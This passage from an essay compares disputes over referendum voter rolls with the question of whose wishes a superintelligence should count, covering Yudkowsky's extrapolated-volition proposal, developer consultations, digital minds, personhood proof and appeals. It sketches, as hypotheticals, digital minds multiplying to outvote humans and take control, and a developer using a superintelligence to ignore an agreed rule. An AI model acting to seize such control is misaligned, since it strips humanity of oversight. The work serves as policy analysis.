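Baum uses "standing" to mean having one's views counted, so the people with standing are the electorate. He argues that the developers cannot let the AI decide who has standing, because any procedure it used would have to start by counting somebody's views. This is the boundary problem, which greater intelligence does not remove. Baum compares the situation to votes for women, which male voters had to approve.

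### Ballots and predictions

The best-known proposal would have a superintelligence predict what people would want if they understood the question better, instead of organising a worldwide vote and carrying out the result. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. If it is in box B, giving him box A does not help him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then act only where those predicted wishes agreed.

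A ballot would collect opinions on a question that most voters had never thought about, while an AI's prediction of what they would want could correct their mistakes. But a voter knows how she voted, and nobody could check the AI's prediction. Yudkowsky saw this problem as a matter of degree. People would accept some predicted wishes as soon as someone explained them, and would find others incomprehensible. He thought the incomprehensible ones should count much more against an action than for one.

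*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) raises the objection that people want conflicting things, so if "human values" means everything that all humans want, the set is effectively empty. Yudkowsky answers this in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article that he and others have revised. Nearly everyone would presumably agree on not being killed by an AI, and nobody needs to agree on pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. Adding a group with different wishes to the electorate can therefore shrink the list of things on which the AI may act at all, as well as shift the majority towards one option.

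In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Whether a disputed group can reverse a referendum result depends on its size and how it votes, but under Yudkowsky's proposal the strength of its feelings would matter too.

In his later article, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with an extreme example. Suppose groups bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. One percent of people want everyone else to suffer, which would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. The expected harm from failing to agree is then 0.01 × 100 = 1, equal to the value of the best future. The other 99 percent would do better to concede almost everything to the 1 percent. Yudkowsky accepted that this rules out random choice as the fallback. A group too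 small to affect a referendum could thus control the outcome of the bargain, and the remedy would be to change the bargaining rule rather than the voter roll.

### Consultations by AI developers

Developers have so far consulted the public about chatbots, and on a much smaller scale.

| Year and organiser | Participants | Who could not take part |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Anthropic with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation | About 1,000 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region | Children and everyone outside the United States |
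| 2023, Meta with Stanford University | 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Residents of every other country |
| 2025, OpenAI | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | Residents of other countries and people who could not read the English material |

Anthropic's participants proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI compared its participants' views with the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages. It had also paid ten outside teams in 2023 to develop methods of public consultation. But companies still write the policies they train into their models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully incorporated the results of its consultations.

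The companies chose the countries, the questions and the recruitment method, and decided afterwards which results to adopt, so the participants were advisers rather than an electorate. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) reports Schuster and Kilov's objection that all current proposals for democratic alignment rely on undemocratic procedures.

A sample is much cheaper than a roll, but it still needs an eligibility rule, because someone has to define the population it represents. Anthropic matched its sample to American adults, so it could not include a Kenyan. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. They treat the question of which humans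 should give feedback as separate from how to combine it, which matters because even a perfectly fair way of combining answers cannot correct for leaving people out of the sample.

### Humans, animals and digital minds

Almost everyone in the world would have a stake in what a superintelligence did, so limiting the vote to those affected would exclude few people, whereas requiring a tie to a territory excludes many. The dispute would be over what kinds of beings could vote. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed starting with the billions of people then alive and letting their predicted wishes decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees, in a later round.

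In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered starting with the adults alive when the AI is created. He suggested that the treatment of borderline cases such as fetuses might not matter much, because they are relatively few. Likewise, Bougainville's out-voters were too few to change its result. This reasoning does not apply to groups that could outnumber living humans.

| Group | Yudkowsky's later article | Baum |
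|---|---|---|
| Children | Included | Excluding everyone under 15 would leave out about a quarter of humanity, though their parents may represent them |
| Future people | Not included, because they are not yet alive | Living people tend to value them less, so an AI would probably neglect them |
| Animals | Left out, because people who care about them can protect them | Excluding them risks cruelty on a huge scale |
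| Digital minds | Not included, because they are not living humans | Excluding them may be unjust, but including them may give them control |

Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. Including them could be a mistake that would be hard to reverse, whereas if they were left out, humans could still decide to include them later. Their predicted wishes might also be very strange. And people who do not care about animals would object to sharing power with them. He admits that the first two reasons would equally justify consulting only the project's own contributors. His case for including all of humanity and nobody else therefore depends mainly on living people being able to object or withdraw their support, which animals and the dead cannot do.

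This is an argument from bargaining power, and the referendum cases give reason to distrust it. The Misseriya had little say in the agreements that decided Abyei's electorate, but that didn't weaken their interest in its pasture. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the argument consistently either, since he includes infants and tribes that have never heard of AI. He says that ignoring powerless people would be unkind, that their relatives might take offence and that they will be present in the future. The last reason also applies to digital minds and children not yet born.

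Those left off the roll could still be protected if voters cared about them. Yudkowsky expects a small minority who care strongly about animals to be enough, because few people would care strongly about hurting animals. Bostrom warned that if the AI acted only where there was broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds. Which of them is right depends partly on what happens if the AI does nothing. A rule that makes inaction easy suits people who are already safe, but it could leave animals in factory farms.

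Digital minds, meaning computer programs with experiences or interests of their own, are the hardest case. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI called Emma whose mind resembles an adult human's. Laws and social rules govern her life, but she cannot vote or own property, and her developer does not let her form political opinions. If being subject to a government's decisions entitles someone to a vote, Emma has as good a claim as any resident of a territory. Baum reports that one way to avoid the problem is never to build AIs that would deserve standing, though he thinks this could mean giving up some of the most capable systems.

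Human voters seem unlikely to extend the roll to Emma on their own. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to forecast public opinion after the creation of the first digital minds. The median forecast was that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for them, but only 30 percent would support further civil rights. Yudkowsky could answer that his system would follow what people would want if they knew more, not what they say in polls. Even if so, Emma would have to wait for others to predict that they would change their minds.

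Some writers have considered excluding people because of their character. Baum asks whether an AI should count the views of murderers and tyrants, and warns that ideas of madness and unfitness have changed greatly over time. Yudkowsky considered giving more weight to the wise and kind but disliked the idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". None of the four main referendum cases used a character test. Even objective ties such as birthplace have caused difficulties, which suggests that a character test would be very hard to apply fairly.

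### A reference date for copies

A government that wants more supporters in a territory has to move them there or wait for them to be born, but a digital mind could be copied in minutes. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that digital minds could multiply until computer hardware ran short, and that they would then control the government under ordinary democratic principles.

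Suppose that 8 billion humans vote and 60 percent choose the same option, a lead of 1.6 billion votes. Someone who prefers the other option makes a million digital minds that share this preference, and their number doubles every month. After 11 months there are about 2 billion of them, enough to reverse the result. The majority in Bougainville was large enough to make any dispute over the roll irrelevant, but in this case even a unanimous human vote would delay the reversal by only two months, to 13 months.

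In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop "voting-clones" from deciding elections. Someone who made copies might have to share one vote with them. Governments could also ration reproduction through permits, or require creators to prove that they could support the new minds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the mass production of minds that reliably support a cause. They would also consider limiting the political power of illegally made copies.

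Neither paper proposes a reference date. The idea is an inference from the referendum cases, where negotiators used one to stop a government from moving people in to vote. The table compares a reference date with the other remedies.

| Rule | Someone who makes a million copies of herself | One new mind, created years later |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | Gains a million votes | Has a vote |
| Copies share their creator's vote | Gains nothing | Shares a vote if it is a copy |
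| Limits on creation | Gains a vote for each permitted copy | Has a vote if its creation was legal |
| Reference date before the copying | Gains nothing | Has no vote |

The authority would have to announce a cutoff date that had already passed, as in Schleswig, New Caledonia and Western Sahara. An announcement that only minds existing next January could vote would cause a rush to make copies by December. The authority should also choose the date before there are many digital minds, because a past date chosen later would exclude minds that already existed. East Timor's rule needed no date because it relied on birthplace or parentage, but a similar rule might not distinguish a copy from its original, since the two have the same memories and, in a sense, the same origin.

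A reference date would also need a rule for minds that existed before the date but were copied after it. Suppose a developer saved one digital mind before the date and started a thousand copies from the saved file afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom observe that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. One solution would combine two of the remedies by giving the saved mind one vote, which all its later copies would share. But after fifty years of separate lives, the copies would be different individuals, and each would still have only a thousandth of a vote.

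The same sort of injustice would affect every mind created after the date. Claire, the invented teacher who reached New Caledonia a few weeks too late, could still vote in French elections and go home to Brittany, but a digital mind would have no other country. If the rule applied equally to everyone, it would also exclude humans born after the date. The proportion of excluded residents in New Caledonia grew over two decades, whereas in the copying example the excluded minds would outnumber humans in just over a year. Baum argues that taking the vote from AIs only because they would win would be comparable to apartheid in South Africa, though he recognises that letting them vote could give them control.

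A reference date would be easier to defend for one founding decision than for all later government, as in Gillot's case, where the restriction covered only self-determination votes. The founding decision should then leave as much as possible open for later minds to change. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many permanent choices early. They suggest saving copies of early AIs so that society can compensate them once it is safe. That would address the loss of resources but would not restore a lost vote.

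Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's values to influence an AI that follows those values, and could even try to change who belongs to society through fertility policy or genocide. A reference date would remove the benefit of extra births, but it would not help people who had been killed. If the AI predicted people's wishes instead of counting ballots, it could in principle include everyone who was alive on the date, so killing people would not produce a more favourable electorate.

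### People out of reach

An AI could include refugees, prisoners and people too ill to vote in its prediction, because it would need only information about them, whereas a ballot requires a polling place they can reach. Yudkowsky includes uncontacted tribes and, if revival turns out to be possible, people whose bodies have been frozen in the hope of it.

The quality of the prediction would depend on how much the AI knew about each person. Yudkowsky imagined that it might have a complete record of someone's brain or only an approximate model. He thought rough models might be enough, because a whole population could be easier to predict than one person. For example, the AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with some proposal.

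An AI's rough models of people would probably be less accurate for some groups than others. Herders and people who cannot read would leave far less evidence than people who write a lot online, and the AI might fill the gaps by assuming that they resembled the people it knew best. Critics of Spain's 1974 census could argue about whom it had missed, but it would be harder to notice that a prediction had included someone and got her opinions wrong.

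Some absent people, such as future generations, can't give any evidence. Baum considers asking living people to speak for them, much as a voter can appoint a proxy. The authority would then have to choose the representatives and find a way to learn their views. Unlike the sheikhs in Western Sahara, these representatives would speak for people whom nobody had met, so no one could prove them wrong.

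Other people might not want to take part. A system that predicted everyone's wishes would include people who had avoided enrolling, like some Bougainvilleans in Solomon Islands, and people who had boycotted the vote, like New Caledonia's independence supporters in 2021, without asking either group. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests considering a ban on simulating living people without their consent. Such a ban might prohibit the detailed modelling that Yudkowsky had in mind, or at least limit it to people who had agreed. Yudkowsky himself worried that a detailed enough model of a person would be a person, and he wanted the AI to avoid making such models even if its predictions were somewhat less accurate.

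If consent is necessary, the authority would again have to find people and ask them, and it would again miss those who were hardest to reach.

### Proof of personhood

The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. They live mainly in poorer countries, and a worldwide ballot that required identity papers would exclude many of them. This could change the result in the same way as the missing birth certificates on the invented island.

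AI also makes the opposite error more likely, because one person could use it to create thousands of convincing false identities. In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people show online that they are real without revealing who they are. Each issuer, such as a government or other trusted organisation, would give a person at most one credential, but someone could collect several from different issuers.

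A few systems already check that each person registers only once. World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. Kenya suspended World's scanning in 2023 and Spain in 2024, both over concerns about personal data. Proof of Humanity, an online register, requires a video, a deposit and the support of someone already registered, and other people can challenge an entry. An applicant without papers could use it, as East Timorese voters could use a sworn statement from a village chief, but it is easier for people whose friends have already joined.

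Digital minds have no irises, so if the authority accepted only iris scans as proof of identity, it would exclude them from the electorate without deciding that they should not vote. In Western Sahara, the proof requirements may also have kept out people who met the eligibility criteria. A rule that admitted digital minds would need some proof that each one was separate, such as a register of running copies, but owners might have reasons to hide copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could examine a private computer, report only whether it had found a violation, and then delete its memory of everything else.

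Proof of eligibility might matter less if an AI predicted people's wishes, since nobody would have to apply. Most voters in New Caledonia didn't have to apply either, because they were registered automatically from existing records. But the AI would still need to know how many people there were, and which of its records described the same person.

### Appeals

Yudkowsky's proposal has no court for challenging a predicted wish. He wanted the predictions to take objections into account, so that if people would later regret a rule, the AI would change it now. When someone asked him what a person who disagreed with the result should do, he answered that it would be silly to argue with one's own predicted wishes. That is reasonable if the prediction is correct, but appeals exist to correct officials' mistakes, and the AI would not count objections from anyone left out of the prediction.

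If 8 billion people appealed at the rate seen in Western Sahara, they would file more than 5 billion appeals. A superintelligence could presumably hear them quickly, so the workload that worried Kofi Annan need not stop the process. But Morocco and Polisario disagreed about which appeals deserved a hearing, and faster hearings would not have settled that. Somebody would have to choose the grounds for appeal before any appeals arrived, including whether it is a good ground that the AI has misunderstood a person's religion, or that it has excluded a mind created a day after the reference date.

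The appeals body would also have to be independent of the system whose decisions it reviewed. Bostrom and Shulman discuss how people who cannot check an AI themselves might come to trust its judgment. Each person could rely on an expert who had examined one of several AIs, and those AIs might agree. This could work for questions of fact, such as whether an applicant was alive on the reference date. It would be less useful for deciding whether a digital mind is a person, because AIs trained on similar human writings might share a prejudice.

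Appeals must also end. The company that already controls a superintelligence might gain from delay, but a hurried deadline could be just as dangerous, since rivals might be close to building their own. The referendum cases suggest setting a final date in advance, giving the last word to a small body that neither side controls, as in East Timor, and leaving any remaining appeals undecided unless they could change the result.

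### Who fixes the rule

Yudkowsky thought programmers had no right to more influence than anyone else, but he accepted that they would have to choose the starting point. As a test of fairness, he imagined careful terrorists trying to build a superintelligence and asked what advice he would give them. Neither side could persuade the other to accept a superintelligence that consulted only people like themselves. The only rule both might accept was to consult the whole world, so he proposed to follow it himself.

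In his later article, Yudkowsky adds that people can agree on such a rule more easily before the AI has produced any answers. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about AI systems that could settle factual disputes. Both sides in a controversy expect the evidence to favour them, so they have a reason to support an honest referee before it rules. The referendum cases support this, but people can also agree early because the wording is vague, and "everyone" is about as vague as "residing in the area" proved to be in Abyei.

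Yudkowsky also worried that most people might turn out to have cruel wishes, for instance that they would allow the enslavement of artificial minds. His later article offers a procedure to deal with this:

1. The AI predicts the combined wishes of everyone alive.
2. It predicts the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and uses them only to approve or reject the whole result.
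3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the prediction without those parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if they had unchecked power.
4. If the contributors reject this result too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors could refuse the result but not amend it, as Papua New Guinea's parliament could with Bougainville's choice. Yudkowsky tried to narrow this veto further by having the AI ignore any hope the contributors had of getting a better deal by refusing. Even so, the veto would give a small group of engineers and funders a power over humanity that others had not agreed to. The authority would also need another eligibility rule to decide who had contributed. Whether that rule included investors could matter as much to the parties as whether settlers count as residents.

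In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI but not steer it. He would also let programmers try about three definitions of what humanity wants, but thought that searching many for one they liked would be gerrymandering. The limit is important because someone who can rerun a prediction under a different rule can choose the result without changing anyone's opinion. In a referendum, by contrast, the parties can only guess how the people on each possible voter roll would vote.

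None of these proposals gives much detail on when the rule should become binding. The cases suggest it should be binding before the system, or anyone who controls it, has the power to ignore the rule. A company with a working superintelligence and no agreed rule would be in a stronger position than Morocco was in Western Sahara, because outsiders could only ask it to give up power and it could predict what each possible electorate would choose.

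Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs could enforce agreements. They imagine two rival parties building such a "treaty bot" together so that both understand how it works. This could fail if one party hid a flaw that the other couldn't find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled party could inspect it, but this would only work if the less skilled party were able to design one.

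### Limits of the comparison

A superintelligence might avoid some of the problems that made referendums difficult. If it could predict votes, it could test a result against every plausible voter roll, even if there were millions, without separate ballot boxes. It could publish only whether the result was the same each time, so a small community would not have to fear revenge for its votes. Low turnout would also not be a problem, though a boycott would no longer show that a group rejected the whole procedure.

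The test inferred from the referendum cases would require every plausible electorate to give the same answer. Yudkowsky is less strict. He would let programmers try another definition if the first gave no coherent answer, and accept one that did. The stricter test would leave less room for gerrymandering, but the AI could then do very little. Electorates of adults, of all living humans, and of humans together with digital minds might agree that nobody should destroy the world, but they would be much less likely to agree on who should own its computers.

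If the electorates disagreed, things would stay as they were. In a referendum, this favours whoever holds the territory, but here it might favour the developer or the fastest-growing population of digital minds. So a rule that the AI should do nothing when in doubt would not be neutral, and the agreement would have to specify who governs in the meantime.

Enforcement would be much weaker than in any of the cases. Nobody could put pressure on a superintelligence that ignored the electorate, or on people who used one to do so, the way other governments put pressure on Indonesia over East Timor. Rules about proof and appeals would be useless unless the designers had already made the system follow them. Referendum law cannot help with this engineering problem, which Yudkowsky considered harder than choosing whom to consult.

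People who lost a referendum could sometimes leave, as in Schleswig. After a worldwide choice there might be nowhere else to go, so the losers would need more protection than Schleswig's minorities had. Letting people live under different rules could provide some. Yudkowsky thought that individuals might eventually have separate futures, but he did not want to begin that way. He thought a collective decision could later create individual freedom, while separate individuals might be unable to change the system as a whole.

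Another way would be to divide resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. They argue that advanced technology would create so much wealth that the split could be almost as good for both groups as getting everything. If so, each side would have less to lose from an unfavourable electorate. In the referendum cases, the parties were fighting over one territory, and neither side in Western Sahara would have been satisfied with a tiny share of it.
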